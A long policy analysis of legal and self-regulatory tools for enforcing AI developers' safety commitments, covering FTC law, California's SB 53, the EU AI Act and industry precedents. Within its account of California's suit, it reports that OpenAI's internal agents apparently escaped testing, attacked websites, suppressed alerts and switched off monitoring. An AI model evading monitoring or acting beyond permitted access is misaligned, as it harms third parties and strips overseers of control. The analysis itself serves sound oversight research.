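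Investors can write safety conditions into the terms of their funding. They can also sue a company that misleads them, but they would normally have to show that they lost money as a result. Companies can defend vague aspirations more easily than statements of fact, so a developer that describes its safety commitments as goals gives shareholders less to sue over. Even OpenAI's nonprofit has mixed incentives as an investor, because it has a right to additional shares if the business grows at least tenfold in value within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the nonprofit's safety committee toward speed.

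An insurer can make safety measures a condition of cover and refuse to pay if the developer neglected them. That threat is weak when cover is small compared with the possible harm. Refusing a claim may also leave victims without compensation.

### A customer that wanted fewer restrictions

A powerful customer can also use its contract to weaken a restriction. In July 2025, Anthropic signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the US defense department. The company barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. These limits were separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy. Early in 2026, the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree.

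Anthropic refused. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a measure meant for suppliers that could endanger national security. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department and said it included similar limits.

The contract was worth at most about four days of Anthropic's revenue, which Gallagher puts at an annual rate of nearly $20 billion in early 2026. The designation was a much larger threat, because it could also drive away defense contractors that used Claude. A private customer that disliked Anthropic's terms could have taken its business elsewhere, but the government had powers that did not come from the contract.

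Anthropic sued in March 2026. That month, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public stance. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law while it considered the company's challenge. Those rulings left Anthropic shut out of defense contracts during the litigation but allowed it to keep working with other federal agencies.

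## Penalties and court orders imposed by the state

Public authorities can enforce a safety commitment without being a party to any contract. They can punish a developer for misleading the public or for violating a framework it was legally required to publish, or they can ask a court to stop an activity that endangers people.

### Punishing a false statement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers and affect their choices, even if the company did not intend to mislead anyone. A practice is unfair if it causes or threatens substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

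This law can give some force to a promise that isn't a contract. Suppose a developer tells customers that it monitors every test of its most dangerous models. If it doesn't, the statement is false, even if nobody gave anything in return for the promise and the developer was free to withdraw it. Since the late 1990s, the FTC has brought many such cases against companies that ignored their own privacy policies.

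The law is harder to apply to safety frameworks. Anthropic now describes many of its targets as goals, which are harder to disprove than claims about present practice, such as "we monitor our models". A developer could also argue that its statement wasn't material, because customers don't choose a chatbot for how its maker tests unreleased models. The FTC presumes that a company's express claims matter to customers, but the company can try to rebut that presumption.

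The law is weakest on penalties. The FTC generally can't fine a company for its first deceptive statement. It must first obtain an order against the conduct, usually through a settlement, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. In 2021, the Supreme Court also took away the agency's main way of getting courts to return customers' money.

Facebook went through both stages. In 2012, it settled charges that it had told users they could keep information private and then let others see it. The resulting order barred further misrepresentations about privacy and required an outside assessor to review Facebook's privacy program every two years. In 2018, newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on as many as 87 million users through a quiz app. A year earlier, PwC, the accounting firm that assessed the program, had told the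 FTC that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. Facebook paid PwC, just as the plants in Gujarat paid their auditors.

In July 2019, the FTC announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion for violating the 2012 order. This was a record for a privacy case but only about a month of Facebook's revenue, and the company's share price had risen when the press reported the figure. The settlement also included a new 20-year order, which required Facebook to set up a board committee on privacy. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, could not dismiss the committee's members on his own. He had to certify every quarter that the company was complying, and a false certification could expose him personally to civil and criminal penalties. The order also barred the assessor from relying mainly on management's statements.

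Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. One, Rohit Chopra, objected that it left Facebook's business model alone and shielded its executives from liability. In 2023, the FTC accused Facebook's parent company, Meta, of violating the new order too, which Meta disputed. The agency's evidence included weaknesses that the new assessor had found, so the stricter rules for assessors may have helped even if the $5 billion penalty did not.

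The case is a useful precedent because the FTC responded to a company's broken promises by imposing personal duties on its chief executive. But the penalty came seven years after the first order, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is publicly known to be under a comparable order. The FTC's first case against either company would therefore probably end in an order without a fine.

### The FTC's inquiry into AI developers

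On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. It had not said whether it had found any violations, as Keith reported in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026). Two weeks later it sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

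The demands run to more than 50 pages each. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that they cover safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The agency would need roughly this material for a deception case, since it could compare what the companies told customers with what their own records show. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that, according to Axios' source, the agency also plans to question top executives and later send demands to other AI companies.

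FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson suggested in September that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests end up hacking someone. He also belongs to a White House AI task force, which Engadget considers more interested in American leadership than in regulation. It is hard to predict whether the agency will bring a case.

State attorneys general enforce their own states' consumer-protection laws and can usually seek a penalty without an earlier order. Florida's suit against OpenAI asks for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). In June 2026, 42 attorneys general opened a joint investigation of the company, as Stan reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (2026). Much of this activity concerns ChatGPT's effects on its users and their data, so it may do little to enforce promises about testing.

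### Punishing the breach of a required framework

California's SB 53 applies even if no customer was misled. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must follow a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including how they test for catastrophic risks, secure their models and manage the risks of using them internally. They must also report critical safety incidents and publish a report with each new model. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the law.

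New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a weaker law without the ban.

| Law | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Power to restrict a model |
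|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish a framework, follow it and report critical incidents | California attorney general | $1 million per violation | No |
| RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours | New York attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
| EU AI Act | Evaluate the most capable models, reduce their risks and report serious incidents | European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |

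The EU AI Act gives its enforcer, the European Commission, much broader powers. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose AI models. If the documents aren't enough, it can evaluate a model itself, and it can fine a company that refuses to cooperate or sends misleading information. It can also require a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model, or withdraw it from the European market.

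When the Commission finds a serious risk and the developer offers to take certain measures, the Commission can also make that offer legally binding. The FTC does something similar through settlements, but the Commission doesn't have to prove first that anyone was deceived.

However, the EU law doesn't cover research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. The Commission might therefore have had little authority over the internal test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Its powers are also only a few months old, so there is little record to judge them by.

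### The Midas Project's allegations

The Midas Project has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The first accusation, which Fortune (2026) reported in February, concerned the disputed safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex.

The second, in September, concerned the missing risk levels. OpenAI promises in its Frontier Governance Framework to publish these levels for cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026) that OpenAI had published none for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July or Astra in September.

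OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit regulatory requirements. But assessing a model under the Preparedness Framework doesn't fully make up for the missing levels, because that framework has no category for loss of control. The levels also determine which protections OpenAI has promised to apply, so leaving them out makes it harder for outsiders to check whether OpenAI has applied the right ones.

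The Midas Project appears to have the stronger case on the second accusation. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its framework, and OpenAI promised in its framework to assign the levels. OpenAI might still have assigned them privately. No court or regulator has decided the question.

### Why a developer might file a weaker document

A law that punishes developers for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune.

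Critics think OpenAI has done this. Not For Private Gain calls the Frontier Governance Framework a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework and identifies four differences:

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework, according to critics |
|---|---|---|
| Critical capability | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No such commitment |
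| Outside testers | Work with them on evaluations and tests of safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Safety Advisory Group | Responsible for reviewing thresholds and safeguards | No such assignment |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Mostly not covered |

The comparison comes from opponents of OpenAI's restructuring, and it omits an advantage of the newer document, its coverage of loss of control. The Preparedness Framework's commitment to outside testing is also weaker than it appears in the table, since OpenAI decides when a release warrants it. But the difference over internal models is important because the most serious incident of 2026 happened inside the company, where the legally required document seems to offer the least protection. California could argue that the document is inadequate, since SB 53 requires frameworks to address internal use, but the law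 sets no minimum standard for what they must contain.

The fines alone probably don't explain the difference. As the earlier calculations show, a $1 million fine is small for a company with OpenAI's revenue, though its lawyers may worry more about a public finding that it broke a safety law. The September accusation also concerns risk levels the company didn't have to promise. A developer could avoid such accusations by dropping the levels from its next version.

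An enforcer can discourage this by refusing to accept vague documents. The Institute for Law & AI discusses a similar choice under AB 2013, another California law that requires developers to describe their training data. OpenAI and Anthropic have published very general descriptions. If the attorney general accepts these, other developers will have little reason to say more. But demanding more detail is legally risky, because xAI has sued, claiming that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets without compensation. In March, a judge refused to block AB 2013 while the case continues, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

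### California's case against OpenAI

California's suit of November 16, 2026, uses laws that are older and broader than SB 53. The complaint's caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law. The state probably chose these laws partly because SB 53 provides only for fines, while the older laws also allow a judge to order changes.

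The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misled the public and customers with public assurances that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but "deliberately omits or removes these protections" while training and experimenting. OpenAI might reply that its testers have to remove some safeguards to find out what a model can do. The state's case would then depend on whether OpenAI contained those tests well enough and described them honestly.

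Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework calls for. This allegation shows how the law on misleading statements can apply to that framework even though SB 53 probably doesn't. If the claim succeeds, a developer couldn't avoid liability just by putting its stronger promises in a second framework, though it could still avoid it by not publishing them.

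The nuisance claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI promised, so it doesn't give developers a reason to promise less. A public nuisance in California is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right shared by the community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). But nobody has written down in advance what level of containment is reasonable, so a judge would have to decide, probably with the help of competing experts.

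Courts disagree about how much nuisance law covers. A California appeals court held in 2017 that companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use inside homes. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment over the marketing of opioids, partly because it didn't want nuisance law to cover lawful products. California courts don't have to follow that decision, and an unauthorized intrusion into another company's computers looks more like a traditional nuisance than a sale does. OpenAI could still argue that it has fixed the problem, leaving nothing for a court to stop.

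### What the state knows and what it has proved

IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI itself reported the 80 or more losses of control, and that they are not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, such as an agent visiting a website it wasn't supposed to. The complaint describes several incidents besides the Hugging Face attack, including intrusions into software repositories and foreign government databases containing sensitive health information.

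The state says it doesn't know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI refused to tell it. According to Headwaters Wire, Bonta served a subpoena on September 30, and the complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply". *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the complaint as saying that OpenAI sent the state public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders. If that is accurate, the state had few internal messages when it sued. Internal messages would be the best evidence for its claim that OpenAI "knowingly" developed dangerous models without enough protection.

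OpenAI says it has been open about the incidents. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company says it published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. It also says it has worked constructively with the attorney general and will continue to. The statement doesn't settle the allegation that OpenAI failed to answer the subpoena, since the company could have published a great deal and still not answered it.

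Suing gives the state stronger tools for getting information. Each side in a civil case can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can punish a party that refuses. Elon Musk lost his suit against OpenAI, but the trial produced the best public evidence of how the nonprofit's safety committee uses its powers. California's case could reveal more, particularly about who decided to keep testing after the June 27 alert.

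No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK described the suit. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reports that Bonta repeated in his newsletter on November 22 that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags".

### What each remedy could change inside OpenAI

California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court held both the OpenAI Foundation and the business responsible and counted 80 losses of control as violations, the total would be $400,000. If it instead counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack, the total would be $88 million. The state could seek much more by counting misleading statements. In a case over the marketing of surgical mesh, California courts counted about 240,000 violations by Johnson & Johnson and imposed $302 million in penalties.

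Even a large fine leaves OpenAI's managers free to decide what to change. They might hire more people to monitor tests, or they might hire more lawyers to review what the company says about the tests. The company would also pay the fine, so the managers who allowed a test to continue might lose nothing. The order against Facebook was meant to address this by requiring Zuckerberg to sign the certificates himself.

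Making OpenAI surrender its profits would be difficult because the July test earned nothing directly. The test may have helped OpenAI finish a model that later made billions of dollars, but a court would have to separate the profit due to unsafe testing from the rest. The FTC has sometimes avoided this calculation by making a company give up the product itself. In 2021, it required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition systems it had built with users' photos. A similar order against a leading AI developer would cost far more. Compliance would also be difficult to verify, because the company could have many copies of a model and its employees would remember how they built it.

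An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, can change daily decisions more directly. Suppose a judge forbids OpenAI from testing a model rated High or above for cyber capability until an independent engineer has certified that the test environment has no route to the internet. An employee who objects to a rushed test could then tell a manager that going ahead would break a court order, which is a much stronger argument than citing a company policy the manager could waive. A company that disobeys an injunction can face daily fines for contempt of court, and managers who knowingly help it disobey can also be punished.

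A court order has to be specific. An order to "test safely" would let OpenAI decide what safety means and could be too vague to enforce. But a detailed order might become obsolete within months as the technology changes. The agents that got past OpenAI's controls in September exploited a configuration error that a rule written after the July attack might not have covered.

A court can deal with some of these problems by appointing a monitor, an outsider who checks whether the company is obeying and reports to the judge. After a federal judge found in 2013 that Apple had conspired with publishers to raise the price of e-books, she appointed a lawyer, Michael Bromwich, to oversee its antitrust compliance. Apple objected to his fees and to his requests to interview senior executives, but failed to have him removed. When his term ended two years later, the Justice Department said Apple had improved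 its compliance program despite its difficult relationship with him.

A monitor at OpenAI would have a stronger position than the evaluators who now work there, because the company couldn't end the arrangement or change its terms alone. But the monitor might not understand the company's records any better than they do. Bromwich had to review training sessions and policies on contacts with competitors, which a lawyer can do. Someone monitoring AI tests would need engineers who can read system logs, and probably AI tools to search them. Prosecutors also sometimes accept a company's own reports on its compliance instead of requiring a monitor, as they did with Boeing in 2021.

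The most useful remedy for California would probably be a narrow injunction with a technically qualified monitor. Fines would still be useful for punishing violations of the injunction. The state has asked for an injunction, but published accounts of the suit don't mention a request for a monitor.

### The risk that companies will disclose less

California's suit relies heavily on what OpenAI has revealed about itself. The Associated Press reports that Bonta cites the company's disclosure in October that internal agents had suppressed alerts and switched off monitoring, and its finding, in a research report published a month later, that more capable models were harder to supervise. OpenAI didn't have to publish that research. Its lawyers may now advise against publishing similar reports, and other developers may also decide not to publish theirs. KPBS notes that Anthropic and Meta have also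 said that their AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have.

Employees could also become more cautious about raising safety concerns. According to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*, Alabama's attorney general has demanded the name of everyone at OpenAI who raised one. Investigators need witnesses, and these employees probably know the most. But an employee who expects to be named in a state investigation may raise a concern only in conversation, or not at all.

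This objection is strongest for voluntary disclosures. Ziosi and colleagues explain that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. But most of OpenAI's 80 losses of control probably fell outside the law's narrow reporting duty, so the state depends on companies to volunteer much of this evidence. It could reduce the problem by requiring reports of all serious escapes and promising lower penalties to companies that report promptly. Agreeing not to use such reports in court would encourage even more openness, but it would also protect a company that had been reckless.

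If the state did not punish incidents that developers disclose, developers could avoid responsibility simply by disclosing them. California alleges that OpenAI has been less open than it claims and has discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. If the state can prove this, OpenAI was withholding information before anyone sued it.

### Slow courts and fast releases

A final judgment in the current case could come years after OpenAI has stopped using the models involved. California sued Johnson & Johnson over surgical mesh in 2016, and the company's last appeal failed in 2023. The case over lead paint began in 2000 and ended in 2019 with a $305 million settlement. By contrast, OpenAI released the preview of GPT-5.6, the full model and Astra within about three months.

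The state can ask for a preliminary injunction, which a judge can grant before trial. California law makes these injunctions somewhat easier for public officials to get than for private parties. If a law specifically allows an injunction and the state shows that it will probably win, judges presume that the possible harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can overcome this presumption by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm, and OpenAI could make that argument about any order that delays training. A judge might also hesitate to halt work that other developers could continue.

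A lawsuit can have an effect before it ends, because a company may change its practices to improve its position in court or reach a settlement. This may partly explain the strengthened safeguards OpenAI describes, although the company had begun some of them before California sued.

### Federal attempts to override state law

Federal pre-emption could also end state enforcement. A valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, and Congress can forbid states to regulate a subject altogether. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on most state AI regulation in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though his order couldn't cancel those laws by itself. In a press release about the subpoena, California Attorney General Bonta's office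 said he had opposed three federal attempts to prevent states from regulating AI.

Supporters of pre-emption are reasonably concerned about inconsistent state rules. A developer can't easily train one model for California and another for New York, so the strictest state may in effect set the rules for the whole country. One federal regulator could also build more expertise than 50 attorneys general. But a federal law that overrides the states without giving anyone comparable powers would leave fewer enforcers. OpenAI's federal proposal, for example, would not let government evaluators block a release.

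A federal ban on state AI laws could affect some of the three legal routes more than others. The ban that the House passed targeted laws that specifically regulate AI and exempted laws that apply to businesses generally. A similar ban could stop California from enforcing SB 53 while leaving its consumer-protection and nuisance laws largely intact. California could still sue a developer that misled people about its safety practices, but it could no longer require the developer to publish those practices.

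## Self-regulation: what it achieved in other industries and in AI

If Congress stopped the states from enforcing AI safety laws, the public would depend more on developers to police themselves. Under self-regulation, companies write their own rules, alone or through an industry body, and check their own compliance. Chemical makers, nuclear power companies and aircraft manufacturers have all worked under some version of it, with very different results.

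### Why an industry body goes easy on its members

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models an industry body that investigates fraud by its members, as some stock exchanges do with brokers. In the model, a broker invests money for a client who can't see how the investment turned out. If it did well, the broker can claim it did badly and keep the difference. The industry body decides how often to investigate and how heavily to punish fraud.

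Brokers stay honest for fear of punishment if investigations are frequent. When investigations are rare, the client has to offer a large fee for good results, so that a broker earns as much by being honest as by stealing. The industry body serves the brokers, so it investigates less often than clients would like, and the fees stay high.

In the main example of *Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (Van Koten and Ortmann, 2014), an investment returns 200 a quarter of the time and 20 otherwise, so a dishonest broker can steal 180. Left alone, the industry body investigates 32 percent of poor results. Under the paper's assumptions about how brokers view risk, a client then has to offer a fee of about 83 to keep the broker honest. If the body investigated 67 percent, a fee of about 20 would be enough.

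The government can also investigate, but each investigation costs it 40 instead of 10 because it has less access to information. It decides how much to investigate after seeing what the industry body does.

| Industry body investigates | Government then investigates | Payoff to brokers | Payoff to clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 8 | 6 |
| 32% | A further 32% | 10 | 9 |
| 67% | 0% | 11 | 13 |

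If the government could not step in, the industry body would choose 32 percent, which gives the brokers 17 and the clients 7. When the government can step in, the brokers do best at 67 percent. The government then investigates nobody, and clients get more than twice what they would if the government did all the investigating itself.

The industry body does only enough to keep the government from stepping in. If a government investigation cost 55, the government would want to investigate just 54 percent of poor results, and the industry body could limit itself to the same share. A government that lacks the engineers or access to investigate AI developers can therefore expect less self-policing from them.

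Van Koten and Ortmann tested the model on 168 people in Prague, who played the industry body or the government for money over ten rounds. By the last few rounds, 50 to 60 percent of pairs made the predicted choices, compared with the 11 percent expected by chance. The participants worked from tables that already assumed brokers and clients would behave as the theory predicts. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn to play this game, but it provides little evidence about whether real industries play it.

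An industry body can also weaken pressure from customers. In *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007) found that such a body's investigations can displace the reputational penalties that clients would otherwise impose on its members, leaving clients worse off. A safety seal from an association of AI developers could have the same effect if it reassured customers who would otherwise leave after an incident.

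### Company rules and a ladder of sanctions

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite proposed enforced self-regulation, which uses a company's knowledge of its own operations without trusting it to punish itself. Each company writes safety rules that suit its operations and submits them to a regulator, which can reject them if they are too weak. The company's own inspectors enforce the rules. If managers overrule the inspectors, the head of compliance has to tell the regulator. The state can punish a violation of the approved rules as it would a violation of the law.

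California's SB 53 has only part of this design, because the state doesn't approve the frameworks developers must follow. Approval would help only if the regulator had enough expertise to recognize weak rules.

Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed a ladder of sanctions. A regulator begins with advice and persuasion, then moves to a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal charges, license suspension and finally license revocation. It moves up only if the company fails to cooperate, and moves back down when the company improves.

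Starting with advice and escalating to punishment helps a regulator distinguish developers that are unable to comply from those that are unwilling. A developer that failed despite honest effort can use the advice, and the regulator has a reason to punish any developer that ignores it. The steps between sending a letter and closing a company matter because a regulator without them will mostly send letters.

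The ladder takes time, though, and requires the regulator and the company to deal with each other repeatedly. A first violation may be catastrophic, and a developer could release several models while the regulator is still issuing warnings. The United States also doesn't license AI developers, so regulators there can't use the ladder's top step, which is revoking a license.

### Chemical companies without an "iron fist"

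In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Many Americans blamed the whole chemical industry, and the share with a favorable opinion of it fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a program that every member had to adopt.

The program had more than 100 management practices but few measurable targets. For example, it required companies to keep reducing waste without specifying by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody outside the company had to check it. The association could expel members but had not expelled any for failing to follow the program. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

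King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members, using a public register of toxic emissions to follow 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect for its size and line of business.

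Companies that joined were larger and better known than the others, and they polluted more than was typical for their type of business. They then improved more slowly, falling behind the rest of their sector by about 0.045 standard deviations a year. After the program began, the yearly rate of emissions reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 among members.

King and Lenox argue that the program protected poor performers, because a company could point to its membership after an accident and outsiders found it harder to tell careful members from careless ones.

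King and Lenox's evidence that the program made members worse is weak. When they compared companies with themselves before and after joining or leaving, the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully in 1990, which would make them look dirtier, or the program may have drawn attention to non-members and pushed them to improve. Their finding of no sign that members improved faster is better supported, but it covers only emissions. The program was also meant to prevent accidents like Bhopal, which are too rare to compare in this way.

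The industry later added outside checks. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes its reply that it had replaced the old codes and introduced a mandatory security program with third-party verification. King has since concluded that the more effective programs discipline members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and often use third parties to check compliance, according to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

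### Which companies keep a promise to police themselves

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to find and report their own violations under an Environmental Protection Agency program. These plants were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, but less likely if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor compliance records were also significantly less likely to follow through.

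An earlier paper by the same researchers, quoted in Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008), found that plants that committed to policing themselves had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution on average. The evidence for this effect was strong among plants with clean records, but there was none among plants with worse records. Regulators also reduced their scrutiny of plants in the program, which makes sense only for the plants that were improving.

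The finding about threats seems to conflict with DeMarzo and colleagues' model, in which a government threat makes an industry police itself. One possible reason is that a company that signs up under direct threat mainly wants the regulator to leave it alone. In the model, signing up alone would not achieve this, because the government sees how much policing the industry does and steps in if it is too little. Close surveillance of real plants may work the same way.

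Another possibility is that regulators threatened the plants they already distrusted, which might have neglected their promises anyway. Short and Toffel could compare plants with similar records, but managers' dishonesty doesn't appear in the records until somebody catches it.

Based on these findings, a government could relax inspections only for AI developers that have kept their commitments under close observation. Most leading developers began publishing safety frameworks in 2023 or later, so they have had little time to build such a record.

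### Peer inspection at nuclear power plants

US power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. They feared that another accident at any plant could lead the government to close every plant. The political scientist Joseph Rees described this shared risk in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), his history of the institute.

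An INPO team includes specialists borrowed from other power companies and spends about two weeks at a plant. It watches operators at work, interviews staff and examines records, then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. INPO keeps its reports confidential, but it shares the ratings with the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting, so that each can see which companies are endangering the rest. The industry's mutual insurer requires plants to belong to INPO and charges more for those with poor ratings.

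This pressure had limits. At Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by the Philadelphia Electric Company, INPO had criticized management for years with little result. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty.

The company's first recovery plans focused on the operators. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the company a harsh assessment that put much of the blame on senior management. Within months, the company's president resigned and its chairman retired early. The NRC fined the company $1.25 million that summer and allowed the first reactor to restart in 1989, after new managers had reorganized the plant.

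INPO knew a great deal about Peach Bottom, but the plant's operator could ignore its criticism while the plant was running. After the NRC closed the plant, the operator needed to persuade others that it had changed, and a bad assessment from its peers became much more damaging. INPO could also take its concerns directly to the NRC. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice disclosed its assessment to the regulator, which then inspected and in one case ordered a shutdown.

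Nuclear plants became more reliable in the 1980s, with automatic emergency shutdowns falling from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in 1990. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. Nearly every nuclear company belonged to INPO, so researchers had no group of non-members for comparison.

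Peer inspectors can also miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO's reviewers nor the NRC's inspectors had caught it.

### Boeing employees who certified Boeing aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do part of its work, because it doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of every design. Since 2009 Boeing has run much of this delegated work itself. When it developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees could act on the FAA's behalf, while the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

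These employees worked for the regulator and the company at the same time. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39 percent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

The 737 MAX had a new system, MCAS, that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down on a signal from a single sensor. Boeing originally intended it only for rare high-speed maneuvers, but later extended it to low speeds and made it more powerful. The FAA staff who decided how much training pilots needed did not know about the change, and they let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor signals set off the system in both of the aircraft's fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019.

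In January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. It agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly to compensate airlines. Only $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. Prosecutors charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the government but agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing improved its controls against fraud. They didn't require an outside monitor. They charged one of the two pilots, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

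In January 2024, two days before the 2021 agreement's three-year term ended, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Investigators found that workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place. That May, prosecutors told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up and enforce an adequate program against fraud. Boeing disputed this.

In July 2024, Boeing agreed to plead guilty and accept an independent monitor. A federal judge rejected the deal in December, objecting to how the government would select the monitor and to the court's small role. The Justice Department then dropped its demand for a guilty plea. In a new agreement in May 2025, Boeing promised to spend more than $1.1 billion on fines, compensation and safety, and to hire a compliance consultant instead of accepting a monitor. The judge dismissed the case that November at the government's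 request, although he wrote that the agreement did not secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe.

Prosecutors themselves said Boeing broke its agreement, but the company still avoided a conviction. A conviction could have put its defense contracts at risk, which may have made prosecutors more willing to settle.

The FAA could act faster because Boeing needed its approval to build and deliver aircraft. In 2019 it took back the job of approving each new 737 MAX for flight. After the panel blew out, it limited production to 38 aircraft a month and didn't raise the limit until October 2025. It could impose these measures without first proving fraud to a jury. A 2020 law also requires the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and forbids companies from interfering with those employees' work.

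Delegation alone doesn't explain the 737 MAX crashes. The FAA had delegated certification work to manufacturers' employees for decades, during which flying became far safer. But Boeing was rushing to compete with a new Airbus model, and the FAA depended on the company to tell it when a system whose review had been delegated became more dangerous.

### What the nuclear program had that the others lacked

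| Program | Who checks | Who learns the result | Who can stop work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | The company | The trade association | Nobody in the program |
| Nuclear plants under INPO | Specialists from INPO and other companies | Chief executives, the insurer and sometimes the regulator | The regulator |
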